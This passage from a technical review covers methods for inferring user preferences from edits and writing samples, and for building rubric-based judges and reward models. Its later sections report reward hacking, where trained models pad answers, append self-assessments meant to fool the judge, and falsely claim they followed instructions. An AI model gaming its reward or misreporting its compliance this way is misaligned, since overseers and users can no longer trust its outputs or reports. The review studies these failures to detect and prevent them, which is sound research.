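Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits, and CIPHER, an algorithm that uses it. The aim is to reduce how much a user has to edit over time. They measure this by edit cost, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version. If we count each word as a token and ignore punctuation, the Patel email has an edit cost of 6, because three words need replacing and three need deleting.

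CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model. Fine-tuning a copy for every user would be expensive, and it could undo the safety that developers tested before release. The algorithm keeps a memory of written descriptions instead, and handles each new task as follows:

1. It computes an embedding of the task, such as the notes for an email, and finds the one or five most similar earlier tasks.
2. It retrieves the preference description stored with each of them. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
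3. The model writes a draft using that description.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER calculates the edit cost.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. It then stores the description with the task.

After the Patel email, the memory might contain "informal, short, uses first names". CIPHER would retrieve this for a similar message to another colleague but, if the embeddings work well, not for a letter to the bank.

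Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of source document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER was not told the document type and had to infer it from the text. The table shows the average edit cost per document, calculated from the published totals.

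| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description for all documents, updated after every edit | 290 | 134 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, no description | 193 | 162 |
| CIPHER, five descriptions, MPNet embeddings | 165 | 50 |
| CIPHER, five descriptions, BERT embeddings | 179 | 42 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 31.7% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with no learning. The best version was different for each task, so a developer who had to choose a single version would do slightly worse on one of the tasks. For summaries, a single description covering all documents was worse than no learning. A rule such as "likes bullet points" can apply to someone's notes but not to anything else they write.

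The descriptions were less accurate than the reduction in edit cost might suggest. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true preference for that type of document than to those for the other types. The four versions of CIPHER passed this test for 48 to 57% of summaries, where guessing would give 20%, and for 36 to 49% of emails, where guessing would give 25%. In both tasks, the version with the most accurate descriptions also had the highest edit cost. Edit costs varied a lot between runs, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a low edit cost as proof that the description is right.

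CIPHER also took many rounds to infer some preferences. In round 12 of one run, it described the preference for film reviews as a "straightforward, clear, and concise writing style". By round 123, it had found the preference for a question-and-answer format.

People took part only in small checks of the summaries. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one based on past edits. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference assigned by the researchers rather than their own taste. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the assigned preference. Real users also edit for reasons other than taste, and CIPHER could wrongly infer a style preference from the correction of a wrong date.

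### Learning from writing samples

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with the PRELUDE test. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five preferences for summaries, and other preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The simulated user can only accept a draft or edit it, so a draft that meets two-thirds of the user's preferences may be accepted, and nothing then pushes the algorithm to improve. A draft also influences the person who edits it, so someone who would have written three lines may only trim the assistant's ten-line draft.

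In their own benchmark, PLUME, the user and the assistant therefore each write the text independently. Their method, PROSE, learns from the user's version in two stages. In the first stage, the model writes a text from its current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's version, and revises the description to reduce the difference. It repeats this process up to five times.

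The second stage guards against reading too much into one sample. PROSE breaks the descriptions into components such as "use emojis", and a language model scores from −2 to 2 how well each relevant earlier sample supports each component. PROSE drops any component whose average score is too low. If the user joked in one email and was serious in the next three, PROSE would probably drop "makes jokes".

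GPT-4o played the users and supplied five writing samples for each. The table's first results column shows how well the assistant's writing followed the user's true preferences, rescaled so that 0 is the score of a model with no information about the user and 100 is the score of a model with the true preferences in its prompt. The second column shows an AI judge's rating of how similar the inferred description was to the true one. The true preferences scored 3.87 on that scale.

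| Method | Writing matches preferences | Similarity of description |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER, one description | 40 | 1.44 |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 61 | 1.34 |
| PROSE | 73 | 1.49 |
| Past writing samples in the prompt, no description | 84 | – |
| PROSE and past samples together | 88 | 1.37 |

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points, of which 21 came from better-worded prompts and 12 from the new procedure. The check against several samples added less than two points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this check mostly removed components that did little harm, such as "be concise and direct", which the model would have followed anyway.

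PROSE's descriptions were hardly more accurate than CIPHER's on average. They were closer to the truth for summaries but further from it for emails. An assistant can write in roughly the right way from a description that is still mostly wrong, which matters to a user who wants to read and correct their profile.

Showing the model past samples worked better, on average, than describing them, but PROSE did slightly better when GPT-4o was the assistant. Samples were better at conveying a format, such as a tweet, and descriptions were better at conveying a tone, such as sharp criticism. Sixteen people compared the texts and, 69% of the time, preferred those written with both a description and samples to those written with samples alone.

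A description also needs about a tenth as many tokens in the prompt as a set of samples, and a user can edit it. But small changes can have unexpected effects. When the researchers sorted a description's components by length instead of leaving them in the model's order, performance fell by an average of 11%.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that examples of a person's judgements are more useful when they come with that person's own explanations. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements on pairs from HH-RLHF, then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. To predict an individual annotator's judgements, the researchers put one to eight of that person's judgements in a model's prompt, with or without the explanations and a log of what the person had clicked and read. The best results were up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate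 than those of a judge given no information about the person. Explanations helped most, while the logs often made predictions worse.

The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of data, so a typical gain would be smaller. The method also learns from examples without writing any rules, so the user has nothing to inspect. People whose judgements differed from the consensus were harder to predict, although they have the most to gain from personalisation.

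### Constitutions from a dozen labels

ICAI does produce written rules. Findeis and colleagues used it to write personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, from 12 labels for one and 9 for the other. They chose users who seemed to have different preferences and limited each constitution to three principles. They also wrote constitutions for two groups of PRISM annotators. Group A, described earlier, came from one region and supplied 30 pairs in which the annotators preferred Mistral-7B's response. Group B came from another region and ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. It supplied 80 pairs in which the annotators rejected that model's response.

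The table shows how many labels a GPT-4o judge reproduced, averaged over six runs.

| Labels | Judge without a constitution | With their own constitution | With the other user's or group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12) | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| User B (9) | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Group A (30) | 17.5 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Group B (80) | 45.7 | 49.2 | 30.3 |

A personal constitution improved the judge's agreement with the user's labels by about one label for user A and half a label for user B. Findeis and colleagues had too little data to set any aside for testing, so they tested the judge on the same labels that ICAI had used to write the constitution. They consider this acceptable because they wanted to explain the existing labels, not predict new ones. The results can therefore show that a short list of principles describes a user's recorded choices, but not that it would help an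 assistant answer that user's next question.

Findeis and colleagues also conclude that the constitutions capture individual differences, because each worked better for its own user than for the other. But each constitution was tested on the same labels it had been fitted to when it was tested on its own user, and on new labels when it was tested on the other. If we fitted two constitutions to separate halves of one person's labels, each would probably work better on its own half too.

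For users A and B, the researchers prompted the model to suggest rules specific to the pair of responses it was shown. The constitution that best fitted user A's labels favours responses that avoid anachronisms, leave out "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions" and give context for the word "plagiarism". These rules mostly record what user A asked about. User B's rules are closer to a personal taste, since all three published examples favour stories or arguments that don't end abruptly, but most readers would share that taste.

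The group results are slightly better evidence. Group A's constitutions mostly favour concise answers, and they matched only 30 of group B's 80 labels, where guessing would match 40. The rules were fitted and tested on different data, and this result would be unlikely if A's rules had nothing to do with B's labels. However, Llama-2-7B wrote the losing response in all 80 pairs. If its responses tended to be more concise than the winning ones, a rule favouring concise answers would do badly whoever the annotators were.

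Researchers could test whether the groups are distinctive by running ICAI on pairs in which people from other regions also preferred Mistral-7B or rejected Llama-2-7B. If the same principles appeared, they would describe the models rather than the regions.

### One weight at a time

With few labels per person, another approach is to start from what most people like and adjust only one or two features. Movva and colleagues did this with WIMHF on the Community Alignment dataset, where many annotators rated enough conversations to be studied individually. In their regression, each annotator a has their own weight for feature j:

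Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_{j,a} z_j + γℓ), where β_{j,a} follows a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j.

As before, z_j is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in length. The mean β_j shows what annotators like on average, and τ_j shows how much they differ.

Annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. The mean preference for paragraphs is −0.37, so most annotators prefer lists, but the standard deviation is 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. The standard deviation is 0.22 for emphasising sustainability and 0.07 for discussing food. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, based on the share of a fitted normal distribution that lies above zero rather than a count of people.

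They then tested whether an annotator's own weight improves predictions. They fitted a general model to people with few annotations, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active annotators to adjust the weight on paragraphs. The adjustment starts from the average and moves only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose someone's 16 conversations alone suggest a weight of +0.5, give or take 0.6. Because that uncertainty is larger than the spread of weights across the population, combining the estimate with the average gives only about −0.08. The model then predicts almost no preference between lists and paragraphs for this person.

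Personalising this one feature improved AUC on new conversations by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. When only a few conversations were used, it helped to choose those whose two responses differed most in format. The gain is small, partly because most annotators are so close to the average that personalising barely changes the predictions for them. A person who dislikes bullet points may still notice a large improvement that would not show up in an average over all annotators.

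### Letting people correct what the model infers

Small samples are less of a problem if the person can say which inferences are wrong. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that states what it has inferred after each choice and lets the person correct it. To do this, it needs dimensions that have both a name and a numerical value, and it finds them in five stages:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
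2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, or about 1,000 reasons in all.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into a short list of dimensions. Each has a name and descriptions of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, the model compares many pairs of options, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for every option.
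5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches the scores, so the system can place new options on the dimension as well.

For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth, humour and visual spectacle. *The Color Purple* is an example of high emotional depth, and the parody *Meet the Spartans* is an example of low emotional depth. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions include moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

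Suppose someone chooses *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*. The system picks the three dimensions on which the films differ most and writes a statement about each, such as "You love emotional depth." In one version, the person keeps or removes each statement. In the other, they choose one of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". Someone who chose the film for its director could remove the statement about emotional depth or choose "indifferent". Their choice of film alone couldn't show that emotional depth didn't matter to them. But they can't add a dimension that isn't on the list.

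The system then averages the corrections into a profile θ̄ and looks for the weights θ that minimise

−log-likelihood of the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term favours weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third keeps them close to the profile that the person has corrected. A larger μ makes the corrections count more relative to the choices.

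Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Everyone made 20 choices. In each experiment, about a third of the participants only made choices, a third also kept or removed statements, and a third also chose levels. The earlier comparison between named and random dimensions used data from the group that only made choices.

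The table shows what the corrections added for the other two groups, compared with a model that used the same named dimensions but only the choices. For the first column of results, the researchers selected λ, μ and the way of converting levels into numbers using other participants' data. The second column uses the settings that were running during the experiment. The last column shows how much people preferred the summary based on their corrections, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour it.

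| Experiment | Type of correction | Accuracy, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy, live settings (points) | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

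With tuned settings, corrections improved accuracy in three of the four cases. With the settings participants used, corrections clearly helped only when people kept or removed statements about dilemmas. Those settings gave the corrections too much weight. The best value of μ differed between the two experiments, so a developer would need a pilot study for each new subject. The researchers suggest about 50 people.

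People nevertheless preferred the corrected summaries in all four cases, most strongly for films, where the corrections had barely improved accuracy at the time. They also rated predictions based on their corrections as more accurate than those based on their choices alone. Their approval may be valuable even where accuracy doesn't improve, since people have a reasonable claim to decide how a system describes them.

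Corrections helped most when a user had made only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. They are therefore best suited to new users, about whom a system has little other information.

Extending the method to chatbots may be harder. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to chatbot responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, whereas ten dimensions captured about 15% for dilemmas or films. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more. For example, "actionability", "practicality" and "efficiency" were separate dimensions, and a user who saw all three would have trouble knowing which to correct. The researchers did not test these dimensions with participants.

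### Control, stereotypes and narrowing

The main benefit of readable rules is that users can see and change what an assistant assumes about them. A reward model fitted to the same person might predict their choices better, but they couldn't open it and delete "likes long answers". This benefit depends on the user knowing that the profile exists and on the description being accurate, which many were not in these tests. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that inferring someone's preferences can invade their privacy, and argue that developers should do it only with explicit consent. A written profile could also make a leak worse, because anyone who obtained it could read it.

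Group constitutions carry an additional risk because a developer could apply them to people who never supplied a label. Movva and colleagues found that the preference for paragraphs varied with annotators' age, gender and education. These differences are statistically significant, but even small differences can be significant in a large dataset.

Suppose two groups' average weights on paragraphs differ by 0.2, and individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.42. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average would have the higher weight only about 63% of the time. An assistant that chose its format by group would be wrong about many people, and a few conversations with a user would be more informative than the user's group. Group results are more useful for checking whether a product works badly for some of its users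 than for deciding how to treat an individual.

Movva and colleagues warn that personalisation can also create echo chambers. They propose adjusting only low-risk features, such as format, and leaving political and moral content alone. WIMHF makes this possible because each weight belongs to a named feature.

The line between style and substance isn't always clear, though. An assistant that follows a style rule such as "prefers short answers" might drop the warning from an answer about medicines. A developer could limit this risk by giving some rules priority over any personal profile.

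Narrowing can also happen without any political content. CIPHER treats a lightly edited draft as confirmation of the description it used, so a user who is too busy to make corrections will strengthen a wrong description. Once an assistant writes only in lists, its user can't choose a paragraph, so the new data can't reveal a change in taste, just as a dataset of secular responses can't measure a preference for religious ones. Occasionally offering a response that goes against the profile would slightly inconvenience the user but could reveal that the profile is wrong.

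## What happens when extracted principles are used to judge or train models?

An AI judge with a list of extracted principles can do the work of a reward model. It can choose between new responses, which produces labels for training, or it can score each response directly. Recent papers usually call the list a rubric and each item in it a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward for a rubric with K criteria:

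reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

Here s₁ is the judge's score for the response on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on.

Some methods, such as ICAI, extract one rubric for a whole dataset, while others write a new rubric for every prompt. For the household assistant, a rubric for the whole dataset might include "warns about a danger", while a rubric for the bleach question might include "says that the mixture gives off chlorine gas". The criterion about chlorine gas is easier to check, but a rubric for every prompt means thousands of rubrics, too many for anyone to read. Whatever they have in common is hidden in the weights of the model that writes them.

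### One rubric from 70 pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Auto-Rubric, which extracts one rubric for a whole dataset. For each preference pair, the language model Qwen3-32B is given the label showing which response was preferred and writes criteria that could explain it. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge's choice doesn't match the label, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. The first attempts reproduced 86.1% of the human labels in HelpSteer3 and 93.9% of the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback. After revision, the figures were 95.8% and 99.2%.

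Many of the resulting criteria repeat each other. Auto-Rubric works through the pairs in batches of ten, and after each batch it selects a varied set of criteria using a measure called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)).

E contains the embeddings of the n criteria, so EᵀE is a table of how similar each criterion is to every other. I is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. The tolerance ε, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much small differences count.

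If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, a near-synonym with a similarity of 0.9 raises it to 0.88, and an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Copying one of two unrelated criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the copy increases n without adding anything new. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when new batches no longer help. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, full coverage, and faithfulness to the story or context.

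The coding rate does not depend on the labels. "Mentions chlorine gas" is unlike the other household criteria, so it would score well even though it applies to only one pair in eight. Selecting criteria by coding rate still beat random selection by 3.2 percentage points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark.

The table shows accuracy averaged over six judges and four benchmarks, calculated from the published results. In most benchmark pairs, one response is better for a definite reason, such as being correct or safe.

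| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 82.7% |
| A hand-written prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark | 83.7% |
| ICAI principles | 84.4% |
| Auto-Rubric, from UltraFeedback | 85.0% |
| Auto-Rubric, from HelpSteer3 | 85.5% |

Auto-Rubric's lead over ICAI is about one point, and ICAI did better with one of the six judges. Human and GPT-4 labels produced almost equally good rubrics. These results suggest that the rubrics mostly serve as reminders of what a good answer looks like, and capture little that is specific to one group of annotators. On new HelpSteer3 pairs where one of the five headings favoured a response, the annotators preferred the same response only 59 to 68% of the time, depending on the heading.

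Xie and colleagues emphasise that they needed only 70 preference pairs. With their rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a Skywork reward model built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without a rubric, so the rubric added only 6.5 points to what the model could already do. The best Skywork model averaged 90.9% across the four benchmarks, higher than any judge with a rubric.

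### Rules added to a reward model

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, kept an ordinary reward model and added rules to it. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 justify 256 choices from UltraFeedback, then extract rules from the reasoning it wrote before each answer. Merging similar rules cut the list to 1 or 2% of its original size. During training, a small judge decides whether a response satisfies each rule, and the reward is

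10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 + reward model's score − penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A response that satisfies 80% of the rules therefore gets 0.5 from them, and one that satisfies 90% gets 1.5.

A Llama 3 8B model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The same training without the rules gave 15.1%, and the best alternative, which adjusted the training settings to limit length, gave 16.8%. The gain was smaller on new UltraFeedback prompts, where the model beat its starting version 77.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best alternative.

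Much of the AlpacaEval gain depended on an instruction the researchers wrote themselves. They told the judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. Without this condition, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell to 16.5%, and the UltraFeedback win rate fell to 74.6%, below the 75.9% for training with no rules. The extracted rules therefore added little on their own. They may have helped in combination with the conciseness condition, but testing this would require a run with that condition and no rules.

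Wang and Xiong also tested for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without giving better answers. They trained for twice as long and checked quality along the way. On UltraFeedback, ordinary training and a version with a length penalty began to get worse, while AutoRule and the version with adjusted settings held steady. AutoRule finished about five points ahead of the adjusted version on AlpacaEval. Each check used only 128 prompts, so the margin of error was around seven points. Padding answers is one of the most common ways to game a reward model, so the conciseness condition may explain this result too.

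### A new rubric for every prompt

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model prompts with better and worse responses, and had it write rubrics made up of hard rules and principles. Hard rules are requirements stated in the prompt, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles are general qualities such as originality. They then fine-tuned one small model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to judge responses with them.

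The resulting judge averaged 70.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best competitor of similar size. The judge's base model scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training. Much of the gain came from checking whether responses followed instructions. The judge beat that competitor by 67.0% to 55.2% on one instruction-following test, but by only 67.0% to 65.2% on human preferences from HelpSteer3. Hard rules come from the prompt, so they would be the same whatever the annotators preferred.

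Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that the OpenRubrics data contained many unnecessary criteria. Deleting a few from each rubric and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points. In their own method, a language model analyses each response separately and quotes the passages that support its analysis. A larger model then turns the differences into a short rubric. They trained a rubric generator on 3,000 examples produced this way. Without rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks. It averaged 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the separate analysis, and 85.8% with CDRRM's. The best conventional reward model in the comparison averaged 81.4%.

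CDRRM's rubric generator, unlike the one in OpenRubrics, reads both responses before it writes the rubric. In one example, the user wanted an executive summary, and the longer response broke off mid-sentence. The first rule in the rubric was that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. That is a sensible criticism, but hardly anyone would have set it as a standard in advance. A generator that already favors one response can write criteria to suit it, so some of the gain may come from having a second model assess the answer.

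Judges can do worse with rubrics than without them when the rubrics come from a model that wasn't specially trained to write them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small judges on UltraFeedback, then gave each one rubrics written by the model it was built from. Average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the judge built on Tulu3-8B but rose slightly, from 74.7% to 75.6%, for the one built on Qwen3-8B.

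To find out why, they had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and picked 300 difficult pairs that each had a good rubric and a bad one:

| Judge | Bad rubric | No rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 39.6% | 50.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% |

A bad rubric can clearly mislead a judge that would otherwise have been right. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so rubrics rated "good" were by definition more likely to point to the right answer.

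As a remedy, C2 samples 16 rubrics for each pair and measures how far each moves the judge towards or away from the correct label. It then trains the generator to write helpful rubrics and the judge to ignore misleading ones. This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. However, the original Tulu3-8B judge reached 70.4% when given rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B, so a weak model gains more from a better rubric writer than from learning to ignore its own misleading rubrics.

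### What the consistency filter removes

Auto-Rubric, OpenRubrics and CDRRM all apply a consistency filter. A judge applies each rubric to the preference pair it came from, and the rubric is discarded or revised if the judge doesn't reproduce the pair's label. This removes rubrics that are unclear or favour the wrong response. In Auto-Rubric, revising criteria with this check scored 2.3 points higher on RM-Bench than revising them without it, but only 0.3 points higher on RewardBench 2, which is about the normal variation between runs.

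The filter is much easier to pass than ICAI's test, which applies every principle to all the pairs. "Mentions chlorine gas" would pass because it gives the right answer on the bleach question. Repeated attempts weaken the filter further. If the rubrics were useless and the judge guessed, a single attempt would pass half the time, and at least one of ten would almost certainly pass. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to images, calls the check only a "weak safeguard" against models reinforcing their own errors.

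The filter also changes which preferences remain in the data. Suppose annotators disagree about length, and in 100 pairs they chose the brief response 50 times and the detailed one 50 times. The judge is biased towards detail, so with a suitable rubric it reproduces 90% of the labels that favour detail but only 60% of those that favour brevity. The filter then keeps 45 pairs for detail and 30 for brevity, which turns an even split into a 60% majority for detail. A generator trained on these pairs will learn to write rubrics that favour detail.

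The filter doesn't distinguish between wrong labels, difficult questions and unusual but sincere tastes, so the discarded pairs can include all three. Auto-Rubric failed to reproduce 4.2% of the human labels and 0.8% of the GPT-4 labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 labels more consistently than people do. GPT-4's preferences may also be closer to those of the model writing the rubrics. Reading the discarded pairs, and checking whether some annotators have more of their labels discarded than others, would help distinguish these explanations.

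The filter also cannot correct a bias that the annotators share. If they chose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one, the filter rejects a rubric that rewards accuracy and keeps one that rewards thoroughness. The bias then looks like a reasonable standard. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in their models and data may survive filtering, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive questions. C2 has the same weakness because it counts a rubric as helpful when the rubric leads to the recorded label.

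*PReMISE* instead filters criteria across the whole dataset, keeping one only if the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs where it applies. This would remove criteria that explain a single pair, but it would also remove a criterion such as brevity if half the annotators liked short answers and half disliked them, even though brevity mattered to all of them.

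### Better answers, and new ways to cheat

Auto-Rubric and OpenRubrics each used its own judge to label pairs of responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with DPO. The table shows the trained models' win rates on two benchmarks, before and after correcting for style or length.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
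| None (original model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenRubrics | 52.9% | 53.1% | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

The rubrics' clearest advantage is in the corrected Arena-Hard scores, which suggests that these models relied less on length and formatting to win. On AlpacaEval, the corrected scores are nearly the same. Both teams took the Skywork results from an earlier study, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

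Kawabata and Sugawara made a fairer comparison by testing C2 against a judge trained on the same preference pairs without rubrics. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval for Tulu3-8B was 25.0% with C2's labels and 19.0% with the other judge's. For Qwen3-8B, it was 40.9% and 38.2%. C2 generates about 2.5 times as much text per judgement, but in a separate test of accuracy, the ordinary judge was still less accurate when given the same amount of computation.

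In these experiments, the judge labelled a fixed set of responses before training began. Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit the judge, because the judge keeps scoring whatever the model learns to write. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that quality on unfamiliar tasks first rose and then fell as training on rubric rewards continued. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with ordinary reward models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early report of models adding long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

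*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how many of 541 responses to prompts with checkable instructions ended with a summary or self-assessment. The original model ended 10 responses this way. After reinforcement learning with a rubric-based reward model called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 this way, and 56 of those claimed that the response had followed the instructions. Its accuracy rose by 12 points under a more lenient marking scheme that also accepts a response if it passes without its first line, last line or bold and italics, so much of the damage came from what it had added around its answers. In a second test, the model failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Training with the OpenRubrics judge produced only 17 such endings and one explicit claim of compliance, but the model still failed 34% of the capital-letter instructions.

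A readable rubric therefore doesn't prevent gaming, but it may make it easier to diagnose. *Rubric Dropout* proposes hiding a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training.

### Does editing a rule change the model as intended?

One of the main arguments for readable principles is that a developer can quickly rewrite a rule they dislike. This assumes that the trained model will then change as intended and otherwise stay the same, and there is little evidence that it will. Models trained on whole ICAI and Grounded Constitutional AI constitutions behaved differently on unsafe prompts, and flipping labels that WIMHF had identified made a reward model favour refusals. But neither experiment tested the effect of changing one rule on its own.

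*RubricOpt* (2026) comes closest. Its rubric prohibited unsupported claims but didn't specify how much evidence "common knowledge" needed. After a first round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model reviewed its own feedback, found this gap and added seven words to the rubric. The researchers then continued training that model in two separate runs, one with the old rubric and one with the new, using the same response pairs, settings and random seed.

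| Benchmark | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 18.05 | 17.80 |

The score on Arena-Hard fell by 0.1 percentage points. With one run for each rubric, even the MT-Bench gain could be due to chance. These benchmarks also measure general ability, so they can't show whether the model made fewer unsupported claims, which was the purpose of the edit.

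A more direct test would measure the behaviour named in the rule. For the household assistant, a developer could change "warns about a danger" to "warns about a serious danger" and train several copies of the model on each version. If the edit worked, the copies trained on the new rule would still warn about bleach and vinegar but stop mentioning the spines on a cactus. The developer would also need to check that the answers hadn't changed in other ways, for instance by becoming shorter or less friendly.
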